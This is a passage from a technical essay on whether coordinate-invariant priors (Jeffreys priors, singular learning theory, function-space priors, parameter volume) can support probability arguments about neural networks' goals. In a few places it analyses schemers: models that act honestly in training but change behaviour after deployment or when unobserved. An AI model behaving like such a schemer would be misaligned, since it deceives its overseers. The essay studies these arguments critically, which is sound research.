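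The line with slope c shows that the problem comes from invariance itself. When training leaves the slope at its starting value, the share of nearly flat lines can be anywhere from 1% to 55%, depending on how the code draws the starting numbers. The Jeffreys prior for a measurement at x = 1 always gives 1%, because it depends only on which lines are possible and how well the measurement distinguishes them, not on how the code draws the starting numbers.

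## What coordinate-free priors imply for neural networks

The Jeffreys prior suits models in which every small change to the parameters changes the predictions, which isn't true of neural networks. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, for example, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output. At such settings the Fisher information matrix has determinant zero, so the Jeffreys density is zero too. A network at these settings computes a simpler function than its size allows, so the Jeffreys prior fits poorly with the idea that networks are biased towards simple functions.

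### Singular models and the learning coefficient

*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) calls a statistical model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the determinant of the Fisher information is never zero. Any other model is singular. Neural networks fail both conditions. For example, swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the predictions.

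To see how much prior mass surrounds a function, let D(θ) be the KL divergence from the true distribution of outputs to the one the network predicts at θ, averaged over inputs. It is zero when the network computes the true function. Let V(ε) be the prior probability that D(θ) is below ε. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ C · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. When λ is low, the mass shrinks slowly as we require more accuracy, so a large volume of parameter space closely approximates the function.

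In a regular model with d parameters, D grows as the square of the distance from the true setting. The region where D is below ε is then an ellipsoid whose width in every direction is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. If only d′ directions affect the predictions, and D is quadratic in those, λ = d′/2. Murfet and colleagues therefore treat 2λ as the effective number of parameters, although it need not be a whole number.

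The coefficient matters in Bayesian learning because n examples concentrate the posterior where D is below about 1/n. If two solutions fit equally well but have coefficients λ₁ and λ₂, the odds of the first over the second grow roughly as n^(λ₂ − λ₁). The tutorial *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* illustrates this with a one-parameter model in which two settings fit perfectly but D is flatter around one of them. If D(w) = (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴, for example, then λ is 1/2 at w = −1 and 1/4 at w = 1. With 10,000 examples, the region where D is below 1/n is about 0.005 wide around −1 and 0.14 wide around 1, so a uniform prior favours the flatter solution by a factor of about 28.

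### How the Jeffreys prior treats simple functions

*Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities* (Watanabe, 2000) compares two kinds of prior on singular models that contain the true function. λ is at most d/2 if the prior density is positive everywhere on its range, and at least d/2 with the Jeffreys prior. For a three-layer network (one hidden layer), the Jeffreys prior gives λ = d/2 and m = 1, even when the true function needs fewer hidden neurons than the network has.

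The network f(x) = a·tanh(bx), with one hidden neuron and two weights, is small enough to check by hand. Suppose both weights lie between −1 and 1, the outputs carry Gaussian noise, and the true function is zero everywhere. The network computes zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the weights that give the true function form both axes of the square of possible weights. Near the axes, D is proportional to (ab)². Under a uniform prior, the probability that |ab| < δ is δ(1 − ln δ), by the same calculation as for the line with slope ab. Since δ is proportional to √ε, the exponent λ is 1/2, and the logarithm makes m = 2. Any other function in the family, such as 0.5·tanh(0.5x), is computed at only two settings, (a, b) and (−a, −b), and has λ = 1.

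For the Jeffreys prior we need the derivatives of f, which are tanh(bx) with respect to a and ax/cosh²(bx) with respect to b. The determinant of the Fisher information is large when these two functions of x have different shapes and zero when they are proportional. For small b they are approximately

bx − b³x³/3 and a(x − b²x³)

Both are nearly proportional to x and differ only in their x³ terms. The determinant is proportional to a²b⁶, so the Jeffreys density is proportional to |a||b|³. If we use that density over the whole square, the probability that |ab| < δ is 2δ² − δ⁴, which is close to 2δ² for small δ, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

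| Prior on a and b | Product ab within 0.01 of zero | Product ab within 0.001 of zero | λ for the zero function | λ for other functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5.6% | 0.8% | 1/2 | 1 |
| Jeffreys (approximate density) | 0.02% | 0.0002% | 1 | 1 |

The Jeffreys prior measures area on the surface formed by the functions. On that surface the zero function is a single point, no matter how many weight settings compute it. Near that point the surface looks like a cone with the zero function at the tip. The area within a distance r of the tip is proportional to r², as it is around any other point.

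In larger networks the gap between the priors becomes enormous. Suppose a network has M inputs, N outputs and K hidden neurons, and the true function needs only K₀ of those neurons. Watanabe shows that under a positive prior

λ ≤ ½ [K₀(M + N + 1) + (K − K₀) · min(M + 1, N)]

A neuron that the function needs adds half its number of parameters to the coefficient. A spare neuron adds less, because setting either its N outgoing weights or its M incoming weights and bias to zero switches it off. The bound uses the smaller of these two groups. With 10 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and one output, there are 120 parameters, and the coefficients are as follows.

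| Hidden neurons the function needs | λ under a positive prior | λ under the Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at most 5 | 60 |
| 2 | at most 16 | 60 |
| 5 | at most 32.5 | 60 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 |

Each time we reduce ε tenfold, a positive prior's mass near a 10-neuron function falls by a factor of about 10^60, while its mass near a 2-neuron function falls by a factor of at most about 10^16. Under the Jeffreys prior, both masses fall by a factor of about 10^60.

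Under a positive prior, simple functions can stay ahead of complex functions that fit better until the number of examples is large enough. Watanabe bounds the penalty for explaining n examples with k neurons by an error term, nD, plus a complexity term, λ ln n. Suppose D is 0.1 higher for the best 2-neuron function than for the best 10-neuron function. Going by these two terms, the simpler function stays ahead until n reaches about 3,600, where its extra error, 0.1n, overtakes its 44 ln n advantage in complexity. If λ is 60 for both functions, the complexity terms cancel and only the fit matters.

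Simplicity arguments depend on simple functions filling more of parameter space, which they do because many parameter settings compute the same simple function. Under the Jeffreys prior, this redundancy doesn't make a function more probable. Someone who adopts that prior to avoid an arbitrary choice of coordinates can therefore no longer argue that a simple goal is more likely because more parameter settings produce it.

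The Jeffreys prior still favours simplicity when comparing networks of different sizes. A network with two hidden neurons has 24 parameters and a coefficient of 12, so if it can express the true function, it beats the 10-neuron network by a factor of n^48, or about 10^144 after 1,000 examples. Watanabe therefore recommends the Jeffreys prior for choosing between models and positive priors for predicting well. But developers fix a network's size before training it, so a preference between sizes doesn't help determine which goal a given network will learn.

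"Simple" here means needing few neurons, and whether simple goals correspond to such functions is a separate question. Murfet and colleagues tried to measure the trend in a ReLU network with five hidden neurons and 21 parameters. They estimated coefficients of 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555 for functions that use three, four and five neurons. The estimates increase as predicted, but the steps are smaller than most of the reported standard deviations. The last estimate is also far below 8, the value from counting the directions that affect the five-neuron function. Murfet and colleagues conclude that D isn't quadratic there, though a fault in the estimation procedure could also explain the gap.

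We can partly avoid dependence on coordinates without using the Jeffreys prior. Any two prior densities that are bounded and stay above zero near a solution give it the same learning coefficient λ, because switching between them changes only the constant C. Uniform and Gaussian priors over the weights therefore agree on λ, as do priors that are uniform in any two sets of coordinates related by a smooth map with a smooth inverse. Cubing isn't such a map, because its inverse has infinite slope at zero. For f(x) = abx, it reduces the flat line's coefficient from 1/2 to 1/6. The learning coefficient is thus robust to most changes of coordinates people would make in practice, but C is not, and it can matter a great deal when data is limited.

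### When the determinant is zero everywhere

In a tanh network with one hidden layer, the Jeffreys density is zero only at settings that a smaller network could match. Some other networks, such as f(x) = abx, have redundant parameters at every setting. The derivatives of f with respect to a and b are bx and ax, which are always proportional. Up to a constant, the Fisher information matrix has b² and a² on its diagonal and ab off the diagonal. Its determinant is a²b² − (ab)² = 0 for all a and b, so the Jeffreys density is zero everywhere. It can't be rescaled into a probability distribution, so there is no Jeffreys prior on the two weights.

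Murfet and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in every ReLU network with hidden layers, at any setting where at least one hidden neuron has a nonzero weight or bias. It happens because of the symmetry of rescaling a neuron's weights. This rules out the Jeffreys prior on the parameters of these networks, which are very common.

For abx, we can solve this by putting the prior on the set of functions, whose only coordinate is the slope c. The Jeffreys prior on c is uniform. Larger networks have a more complicated set of functions. *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning* (Sun and Nielsen, 2019) defines a network's local dimensionality as the rank of its Fisher information, which is the number of independent directions in which its predictions can change. This number varies with the parameters, so the set of functions has pieces of different dimensions, and a single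 volume is hard to define for it. If we measure a sheet of paper and an attached thread by area, the thread counts for nothing. In the same way, a volume measured in the highest dimension gives no weight to functions that need few neurons.

Even where the Jeffreys prior exists, its total mass can be infinite. Herbert Lee's *Priors for Neural Networks* shows that this happens for a network with one hidden layer of logistic (S-shaped) neurons if the weights are unlimited. The posterior's mass is also infinite, because the likelihood doesn't fall to zero as the weights grow. A neuron with huge incoming weights acts as a step function, and increasing the weights further hardly changes its output. Lee's solution is to cap the weights, which typically has little effect on the posterior because the excluded functions are numerically indistinguishable from ones that remain. But the cap is a limit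 on particular coordinates, and the Jeffreys prior was meant to make such limits unnecessary.

Lee also compared several priors using a year of ozone records. One version of the Jeffreys prior gave a bumpier curve than a prior equivalent to weight decay. This is expected from a prior with no preference for simple functions, but it is weak evidence, because a flat prior also gave a bumpy curve and Lee chose the strength of the weight decay only for illustration.

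### Attempts to repair the prior

Sun and Nielsen suggest using a smaller family of networks in which every direction changes the predictions. One could, for instance, vary only a subset of sensitive parameters and hold the others fixed. The Jeffreys prior is then well defined on that family, but it depends on the choice of family instead of the choice of coordinates. Sun and Nielsen acknowledge that it depends on the family, and also that the formula is hard to compute.

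Sun and Nielsen estimate how many bits it takes to describe a dataset of fixed size with a network. Under either a Gaussian prior or the repaired Jeffreys prior, directions in parameter space with very little Fisher information add almost nothing to that number. Watanabe's exponents describe the limit of unlimited data, so they may overstate how much the two priors differ in practice. However, Sun and Nielsen rely on rough approximations and leave experiments to future work.

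They object that the Gaussian prior changes its meaning under reparameterization and that it "double counts equivalent models". But this double counting is why a positive prior favours simple functions, and whether it is an error depends on what the prior is for. If the possibilities are functions, two weight settings that compute the same function are one possibility and should be counted once. A prior meant to predict where training from a random start will end up should count both, because training could reach either one.

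Another possible repair is to give equal prior mass to each region of parameter settings that a given amount of data can't tell apart, whatever the region's shape. The Jeffreys prior does this approximately, but the approximation breaks down in singular models, so one could try to apply the rule directly. This raises the same question about duplicates. Suppose we enlarge a network so that one function has twice as many parameter settings and nothing else changes. If only functions matter, the function's probability should stay the same. By analogy with the universal prior, which gives more weight to an output that more programs produce, it should rise. The rule also treats two networks as equivalent when their predictions nearly match, even if one is much more complicated internally.

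### Directions too thin to measure

A model can be regular and still have many parameters that no realistic experiment could pin down. Abbott and Machta (2023), in *Far from Asymptopia*, show that the Jeffreys prior can go badly wrong in such a case. Their main example is a sum of decaying exponentials, as in the radiation from a mixture of radioactive elements:

y(t) = (1/d) Σ exp(−k_i t)

The d parameters are the decay rates k_i. The simulated experiment measures y at 26 times between t = 1 and t = 5, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. Abbott and Machta kept the experiment the same and increased d from 1 to 26. With three parameters, the Jeffreys prior gave a reasonable fit. With 26, it pulled the centre of the posterior more than 20 standard deviations away from the best fit to the data.

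The expected information from the whole experiment also fell below one bit. With the reference prior for this amount of data, which maximizes that information, it stayed essentially the same for any number of parameters above three. Even a simple bell-shaped prior on the logarithm of each decay rate, which has no special justification, did better than the Jeffreys prior in high dimensions.

A cone-shaped model again shows why the Jeffreys prior fails. The model has one direction that we can measure from data, with a coordinate s that runs from 0 to 50 standard deviations, and 25 directions that are too thin to measure. Each thin direction has width s/50, so it is never wider than one standard deviation. The Jeffreys prior is uniform over the 26-dimensional volume, so its density along the measurable direction is proportional to s^25. The prior probability that s is below 25 is then 1 in 2^26,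 or about one in 67 million. If we measure s and get 10, the posterior centres on about 12, so the 25 directions we can't measure have shifted the estimate by about two standard deviations.

More data would eventually correct this, but Abbott and Machta note that the least important directions in scientific models are often 10^−10 times as long as the most important one. Repeating an experiment M times lengthens every direction by a factor of only √M, so making the shortest directions as long as the longest one is now would take 10^20 repetitions. Quinn and colleagues explain that simplified versions of a model lie on the edges of its set of predictions, while almost all the volume lies far from the edges. A prior that is uniform over volume therefore disfavors simple models.

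Abbott and Machta mention neural networks as models in which nobody knows which details are safe to ignore, but they didn't test any. Sun and Nielsen cite evidence that most directions in a trained network carry almost no Fisher information. That makes a similar bias likely. Its size would depend on how the width of the thin directions varies across parameter space, which nobody has measured for a large network.

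The reference prior for a fixed amount of data avoids this bias because it puts extra mass on the edges, where the simpler models are. So a coordinate-free prior can favor simple models, although this one favors them less strongly as the planned amount of data grows.

### Reference priors for deep networks

Finding such a prior for a large network is difficult because its mass sits on isolated points in a space of millions of dimensions. Gao and colleagues approximated it with a handful of complete networks, each given equal probability. They adjusted the networks' weights to maximize

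H(average prediction) − average of H(individual prediction)

where H is entropy. The first term is large when the networks disagree with each other, and the second is small when each network is confident. The prior therefore consists of networks that make confident but different predictions, like the two opposite coins in the best prior for a single toss.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using labels for only five images per class and treating the other training images as unlabelled. The method reached 85.45% accuracy, well above the 64% of one older method for learning from few labels, but below the 95% that the best method in their comparison reached with four labels per class. They trained for 200 passes over the data, compared with about 1,000 for many of the competing results.

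This demonstration is impressive, but it shows less about reference priors than the accuracy figure suggests. The experiments used four networks and computed the prior as if only two examples were available. The training objective combined the prior with the labels in a way that Gao and colleagues say differs from the correct posterior, and it gave the disagreement between networks a tenth of its proper weight. Accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing, without a borrowed technique that stops training from altering the more reliable predictions.

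The method also doesn't predict what ordinary training does, because it gets diverse networks by training them to disagree. Using four equally likely networks as a prior would also limit any goal's probability to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

### Which inputs count

All of these priors depend on a choice of inputs as well as a model. For a network that classifies inputs z, Sun and Nielsen write the Fisher information as

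I(θ) = average over z of J(z)ᵀ C(z) J(z)

Here J(z) contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, and C(z) depends on the probabilities it assigns to the classes. In practice, one averages over the training inputs, so the matrix has rank at most N(m − 1) for N inputs and m classes. With 1,000 images and ten classes, it can measure changes along at most 9,000 independent directions in parameter space, even if the network has a billion parameters.

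The formula supports an inference about goals that Sun and Nielsen don't make. If two networks behave identically on every training input, the distance between them is zero, however differently they act on other inputs. A schemer and an honest model might be such a pair. A prior built from Fisher information on training inputs can't distinguish them, so it can't be used to judge which is more probable.

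Including other inputs in the average doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a network computes a + bz, where z is 0 throughout training and 1 after deployment, so b is the change in behaviour on deployment. Let a fraction q of the inputs come from deployment, and let the noise have variance 1. The determinant of the Fisher information is then q(1 − q), which doesn't depend on a or b. When q is zero, the determinant is zero and the Jeffreys prior is undefined. When q is strictly between zero and one, the prior is uniform over a and b, whether q is one half or one in a billion. If a and b can each take any value in a fixed range, we learn nothing about b from learning a. The uniform prior over ways of adding 4-digit numbers has the same defect.

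## The view that priors should be placed directly on functions

Someone who finds every choice of weight coordinates arbitrary can place a prior directly on functions instead, according to how plausible each function seems. Many researchers in Bayesian deep learning, the field that works with distributions over networks instead of a single trained one, argue for this. People have beliefs about what a model does, such as that its output should change smoothly with its input, but hardly anyone has a belief about an individual weight, because its effect depends on all the other weights.

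A harmless-looking prior on weights can also imply functions that nobody would have chosen. In *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020), Tran, Rossi and colleagues drew the weights of tanh networks from a standard Gaussian and plotted the resulting functions. As the networks went from two layers to eight, the curves flattened towards horizontal lines. Someone who adopts this prior for a deep network is assuming, probably without meaning to, that the input hardly affects the output.

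A Gaussian process is easier to interpret. A common choice has the kernel

K(x, x′) = α² exp(−|x − x′|²/l²)

where the amplitude α determines how far the function typically strays from zero, and the lengthscale l determines how far apart two inputs must be before their outputs become nearly unrelated.

### Turning beliefs about functions into a usable prior

A network still has weights, so someone has to translate the belief into a form that training can use. Tran and colleagues do this by adjusting the prior on the weights until it produces roughly the right functions:

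1. Choose a target Gaussian process and a family of weight priors with adjustable settings, such as Gaussians with a separate variance for each layer.
2. Pick a finite set of measurement inputs. Draw functions from the target and networks from the weight prior, and record their outputs at those inputs.
3. Estimate the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of outputs, which is the least average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
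4. Change the settings to reduce this distance, and repeat with new measurement inputs.

Gaussian priors on the weights were often flexible enough, and a more elaborate family matched the target closely in a one-dimensional example. But Tran and colleagues call their choice of a Gaussian process as the target "essentially heuristic", since no theory shows that such priors are better.

*Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* adjusts the activation function as well, because the kernel of a wide network depends on it. Learning the activation alone usually gave a poor match, but learning it together with the weight variances worked much better. A network with one wide hidden layer then matched or outperformed the deeper networks of Tran and colleagues.

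A third approach applies the prior to the function's outputs during training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, look for a distribution Q over functions that maximizes

average log-likelihood of the data under Q − KL(Q‖P)

where P is the prior over functions. The first term rewards fitting the data and the second penalizes departures from the prior. Nobody can compute the second term over entire functions, but Sun and colleagues prove that it equals the supremum, roughly the largest value, of the divergence over all finite sets of inputs. In practice, they estimate the divergence on randomly chosen measurement sets.

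Methods that compare outputs can use any prior one can sample from. Treven, Sukhija and colleagues (2025) build such priors from physics simulators in *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*. For a pendulum, they draw its mass and length from plausible ranges, simulate its motion, and add a random function from a Gaussian process to allow for friction and air resistance. With a prior built this way, a radio-controlled car learned a parking manoeuvre that involves drifting, and it needed much less data than competing methods did.

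### A test on drug candidates

In *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) applied a function prior to drug discovery, where chemists test compounds in batches. A good batch spreads risk across compounds, so the model has to predict which ones are likely to succeed or fail together. Their model adds a trainable network to a frozen "prior network", which takes a compound and a random index and gives a different function for each index. They pretrained the prior network to imitate functions drawn from a Gaussian process.

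The main benchmark had 46,000 compounds. Of these, 13,201 were known inhibitors of EGFR, a protein that some cancer drugs target, and the rest were computer-generated decoys. Averaged over 20 random seeds, the method took a fifth as many rounds as a greedy baseline to match the potency of the baseline's best compound, and a seventh as many to match the average potency of the baseline's ten best.

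These gains are large, but the benchmark suited the prior, since about 70% of the compounds were decoys whose potencies came from a function drawn from a Gaussian process. A better rule for choosing batches may also explain some of the gain. A second test is more reassuring, because the method found potent compounds in the company's own library in up to ten times fewer rounds.

In a separate test on synthetic data, Wang-Henderson and colleagues found that the choice of prior made little difference to predictions for single inputs but mattered for joint predictions, which depend on how the outputs at different inputs vary together. Claims about a model's goals also concern how its behaviour fits together across many situations, so two priors could give the same predictions for each situation separately but support different conclusions about the model's goals.

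### There is no uniform distribution over functions

A uniform distribution requires a notion of volume that stays the same when we shift a region. Ordinary space has one, but an infinite-dimensional space of functions has none that is useful. Inside a ball of radius 1 in such a space, we can place a ball of radius 1/4 along each of infinitely many perpendicular directions, with its centre halfway to the large ball's surface. These small balls all fit inside the large one without overlapping. If shifting a ball doesn't change its volume, the small balls all have the same volume, so either that volume is zero or the large ball's volume is infinite.

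*Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) notes that a prior over an infinite-dimensional function space has no density in the usual sense, because there is no volume to define it against. "Uniform over functions" therefore makes sense only after someone picks a finite set of inputs or a reference distribution.

With a finite set of inputs and no restriction on the functions, a uniform prior makes the outputs independent, which is what ruined the count over addition tables. We can avoid this by restricting the functions to a smaller family, but then the choice of inputs matters. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and decays as e^(−kt), with an unknown rate k. If its value at time 1 is s, its values at times 2 and 3 are s² and s³. The probability that more than half of it has gone by time 1 is

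- 1/2 if we spread probability evenly over the value at time 1
- 1/4 if we spread it evenly over the value at time 2
- 1/8 if we spread it evenly over the value at time 3.

These numbers match those in the cube factory example, with three measurement times in place of side length, face area and volume. Each prior is uniform over a model output, and none is defined in terms of the parameter k. The choice of measurement time has the same effect as the choice of coordinates did earlier.

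### Infinite divergences

The KL divergence also causes trouble, because KL(Q‖P) is infinite whenever Q gives positive probability to something that P rules out. For example, a random line through the origin always has an output at x = 2 that is exactly twice its output at x = 1, but that exact relation has probability zero under a typical Gaussian process. Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) prove in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* that the divergence between almost any ordinary neural network and a Gaussian process of this kind is infinite in both directions. They also prove that it is infinite between two ReLU networks with one hidden layer each but different widths, as long as the weights have ordinary densities.

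Two priors can have an infinite KL divergence between them without differing in any practical way. Burt and colleagues point out that models with finitely many parameters can approximate Gaussian processes well. Adding one neuron can make the divergence infinite while barely changing the predictions, so KL divergence is a poor measure of how much two people's priors over functions differ.

If both distributions over functions come from distributions over the weights of the same architecture, the divergence between them is at most the divergence between the weight distributions, so it is finite whenever the latter is. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) relies on this result. But the prior over functions then has to come from a prior over weights. *Regularized KL-Divergence* objects that the method was supposed to avoid this, and instead proposes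 a modified divergence that stays finite.

The approach of Sun and colleagues can give finite numbers even when the true divergence is infinite, but it tends to penalize departures from the prior too little, because an average over measurement sets can't exceed the supremum over all of them. Burt and colleagues tested this on models simple enough to solve exactly, including one with 20 weights and 40 noisy observations. Every approximate version overfitted to some extent, though drawing new measurement inputs at each step worked best.

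Measurement inputs also determine where the prior has a direct effect. If they all resemble the training data, a prior belief about behaviour after deployment may have little influence on the result.

### The most probable function and the most probable parameters

Training with weight decay amounts to searching for the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior. Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023) show in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* that those weights generally don't compute the most probable function.

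One of their examples is a curve with two bumps, each of height e^θ, where θ has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.2. Before any data arrive, the most probable θ is 0, which gives a height of 1, but the most probable height is e^(−1.44), or about 0.24. Comparing the probability of equally wide bands around the two points shows how both can be true.

| | Around height 1 (θ = 0) | Around height 0.24 (θ = −1.44) |
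|---|---|---|
| Probability in a band of θ 0.2 wide | 7% | 3% |
| Probability in a band of heights 0.2 wide | 7% | 13% |

"Most probable" here means having the highest density, so a change of coordinates can make any parameter setting θ₀ the most probable. Qiu and colleagues use (θ − θ₀)³ as the new coordinate, which squeezes the region around θ₀ so tightly that the density at θ₀ becomes infinite.

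To find the most probable function instead, they correct for how much the function changes when the parameters do:

log p(f | data) = log p(data | θ) + log p(θ) − ½ log det G(θ) + constant

G(θ) is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over a chosen distribution of inputs x, where J is the matrix of derivatives from the Fisher information formula. The last term cancels the effect of changing coordinates. In regression with a fixed noise level, G is proportional to the Fisher information, so the correction divides the prior density by the Jeffreys density. Under the Jeffreys prior, all functions would therefore have the same corrected density before any data arrived.

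This also explains the method's worst failure. The Jeffreys density is zero where the parameters are redundant, so dividing by it gives an infinite density. For example, if two hidden neurons are identical, raising one's incoming weight slightly and lowering the other's by the same amount leaves the output unchanged to first order. Qiu and colleagues prove that symmetries of this kind produce such points in almost every neural network. Unmodified, the search would settle on one of these points regardless of the data. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of G fixes this, but the answer then depends partly on the constant.

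The method's performance also depends on the input distribution that G averages over. On synthetic data with inputs between −1 and 1, the method predicted better than ordinary training when G averaged over that whole range, but worse when G averaged only over inputs between −0.1 and 0.1. It also underfitted badly when the assumed noise was ten times its true size. The exact correction requires too much computation for large networks. An approximate version raised accuracy on small photographs from 96.3% to 96.4% in a network pretrained on a larger image collection.

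Qiu and colleagues ask how much dependence on coordinates matters in practice, since engineers don't change coordinates during training and have developed their methods around the standard ones. This is a reasonable defence of weight decay, but it doesn't justify calling a goal likely because the most probable weights produce it. Such a claim should be about the total probability of a class of functions, which is the same in all coordinates for a given prior.

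### Uncertainty estimates that change when the function doesn't

Approximations can reintroduce the dependence on coordinates. The Laplace approximation estimates a trained network's uncertainty with little compute. It fits a Gaussian around the trained weights, using the curvature of the loss and a prior precision λ (one divided by the prior variance). Engineers often choose λ by maximizing an estimate of how well the model and prior together account for the training data.

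*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) shows that rescaling a ReLU network's weights without changing its function changes the prior precision λ that the standard empirical-Bayes Laplace approximation chooses. The paper's simplest case is f(x) = c·ReLU(ax) with positive inputs. If the squared inputs add up to 100 times the noise variance, the procedure chooses λ = 0.50 when a = c = 1, but λ = 0.24 when a = 2 and c = 1/2, which give the same function.

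They then trained a network to classify pictures of clothing and made 20 rescaled copies of it that gave the same outputs up to rounding error. The chosen λ varied by a factor of 4.14 across the copies, and the approximation's class probabilities differed by up to 0.26. In another experiment, the procedure compared networks with 64 and 128 neurons per layer. The wider network lost when both were in a standard form, but it won all 400 comparisons when the narrower one was rescaled strongly enough.

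An exact posterior wouldn't have this problem, because it averages over all the weight settings that compute a function and doesn't depend on which one training found. Pal and Rai put every network into a standard form before applying the approximation. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Every value of γ removes the variation, but different values amount to different priors. In the clothing experiment, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 3.9 percentage points at γ = 0 and 5.6 at γ = 1. Pal and Rai let the training data choose γ, since invariance alone doesn't determine it.

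One could instead look for a weight prior that is invariant under the rescaling symmetry. Kobialka and colleagues point out that such a prior is improper, with a density proportional to 1/|ab| for a pair of weights a and b. In the model f(x) = abx, it gives infinite mass to every range of slopes, so it can't be used to rank one range above another.

### Using a function prior to argue about goals

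Suppose a model's behaviour in each situation has a score, which is positive if the model is honest and negative if it deceives. Give the scores a Gaussian process prior with mean 0 and amplitude 1. If we observe a score of 1 in training, the probability that the model stays honest in a deployment situation one unit away is 65% with a lengthscale of 1 and 98% with a lengthscale of 3.

Both calculations use the same observation, so their results differ only because of what they assume about how far behaviour in one situation carries over to another. People can choose a shorter or longer lengthscale depending on whether they expect scheming or not. They would also have to agree on how to measure the distance between two situations, which is hard when a schemer might react to a single clue that it is unobserved.

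Stating this assumption openly is useful because a critic can object to a lengthscale of 1 more easily than to an argument that "most" networks are schemers, which may depend on an unstated choice of coordinates. But the 65% isn't independent support for the belief used to calculate it.

A function prior can still reflect evidence gathered elsewhere. The pendulum prior is informative because Treven and colleagues built physicists' knowledge of pendulums into the simulator. A comparable prior for AI systems might draw on how earlier models, trained in similar ways, behaved in situations their training didn't cover. It would be only as good as those observations and the reasons for thinking new models resemble the old ones.

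## Whether training finds functions in proportion to their parameter volume

A function's volume in parameter space depends on the choice of coordinates, which makes volume a poor neutral prior. It could still be a good predictor of which functions training finds, because gradient descent also depends on the coordinates, and the engineer's code fixes which ones it uses. Experiments have tested this, mostly on small networks, with mixed results.

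### Why coordinates matter to gradient descent

Suppose we train f(x) = abx on the single example x = 1, y = 1, starting from a = 0.8 and b = 0.1. With the loss ½(ab − 1)² and very small steps, a² − b² stays constant, so training ends at about a = 1.17 and b = 0.86. If the code instead stores cube roots, with a = u³ and b = v³, then u² − v² stays constant, and training from the same start ends at about a = 1.61 and b = 0.62.

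Both runs learn the line with slope 1 because no other slope fits the data. When more than one function fits, the choice of parameters can also change which one training finds. Take f(x₁, x₂) = ax₁ + bx₂, start from a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, and train on one example with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and y = 1. Ordinary gradient descent on a and b adds the same amount to both weights and ends at 0.55 and 0.45. If the parameters are instead the cube roots of a and b, the larger weight grows faster, and training ends at 0.73 and 0.27. For the new input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the first network outputs 0.55 and the second 0.73, although both started as the same function and were trained on the same data.

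Kristiadi and colleagues attribute the difference to the metric, the rule for measuring the length of a step in parameter space. Ordinary gradient descent treats a step of a given size in any parameter as equally long. If we change coordinates and keep that rule, we implicitly change the metric. For a = u³, a small step in u moves a by 3u² times as much, so the old metric becomes (3u²)² = 9u⁴ in the new coordinate. Dividing the gradient with respect to u by 9u⁴ restores the original path, exactly for tiny steps and approximately for larger ones.

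The same correction works for any metric, so invariance doesn't determine which metric to use. In practice, the engineer chooses one by writing the code, which sets the coordinates in which all steps count equally. Adam, a popular variant of SGD, in effect uses a different metric, because it adjusts each parameter's step size using the sizes of that parameter's recent gradients.

Engineers make a related choice when they decide how to scale a wide network. Suppose a linear network has M hidden units, weights of size about 1, and a slope equal to the sum of all the products aᵢbᵢ divided by √M. Shifting every weight by about 1/√M in a coordinated way changes the slope by about 1. With 10,000 units, each weight moves by only about 1%, so the hidden units stay almost as they were. If the network divides by M instead, the weights have to move by about their own size to change the slope by the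 same amount. Greg Yang and Edward Hu showed in 2021 that the scaling of the weights, their starting values and the learning rate determines whether an infinitely wide network learns new features in its hidden layers or essentially keeps those it started with. Kristiadi and colleagues argue that two common scalings give different models with different priors, rather than one model in two coordinate systems, so it is unsurprising that they behave differently.

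### Sharp and flat versions of the same function

Many researchers have linked good generalization to flat minima, where one can change the weights a fair amount without raising the loss much. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) argues that most definitions of flatness can't explain generalization in ReLU networks, because the networks' symmetries let one make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function. In f(x) = abx, for instance, the weights a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 both give a slope of 1, but the loss has a maximum curvature of 2 at the first setting and 100 at the second. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) adds that both sharp and flat models can generalize perfectly on synthetic tasks.

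Kristiadi and colleagues combine the curvature with the metric to get a measure of sharpness that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. But this doesn't help with the two settings of a and b, which are different points in the same coordinates. They leave symmetries of this kind to future work. Murfet and colleagues have a different objection to curvature. They argue that in a singular model, the number of directions that affect the predictions matters more than how steep those directions are.

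Volume works better in this example. Multiplying a by ten and dividing b by ten stretches a small region in one direction and squeezes it equally in the other, so its area stays the same. But the two effects don't cancel when a layer has different numbers of incoming and outgoing weights. Suppose 75,264 weights lead into a hidden layer and 640 lead out. Making the incoming weights 1% larger, and the outgoing ones smaller to match, multiplies the volume of a region by 1.01^74,624, or about 10^322. The volume around one set of trained weights therefore depends on which of many equivalent settings training reached.

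### The volume hypotheses

Chiang and colleagues named the volume hypothesis in 2022. They proposed that, among networks with low training loss, those that generalize well fill far more of parameter space than those that don't, and that this explains most of the success of deep learning. Any bias the optimizer has toward certain solutions would then be secondary.

Scherlis and Belrose distinguish several claims about how training treats volume. The strong volume hypothesis is that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, so the chance of ending at the parameters θ is proportional to

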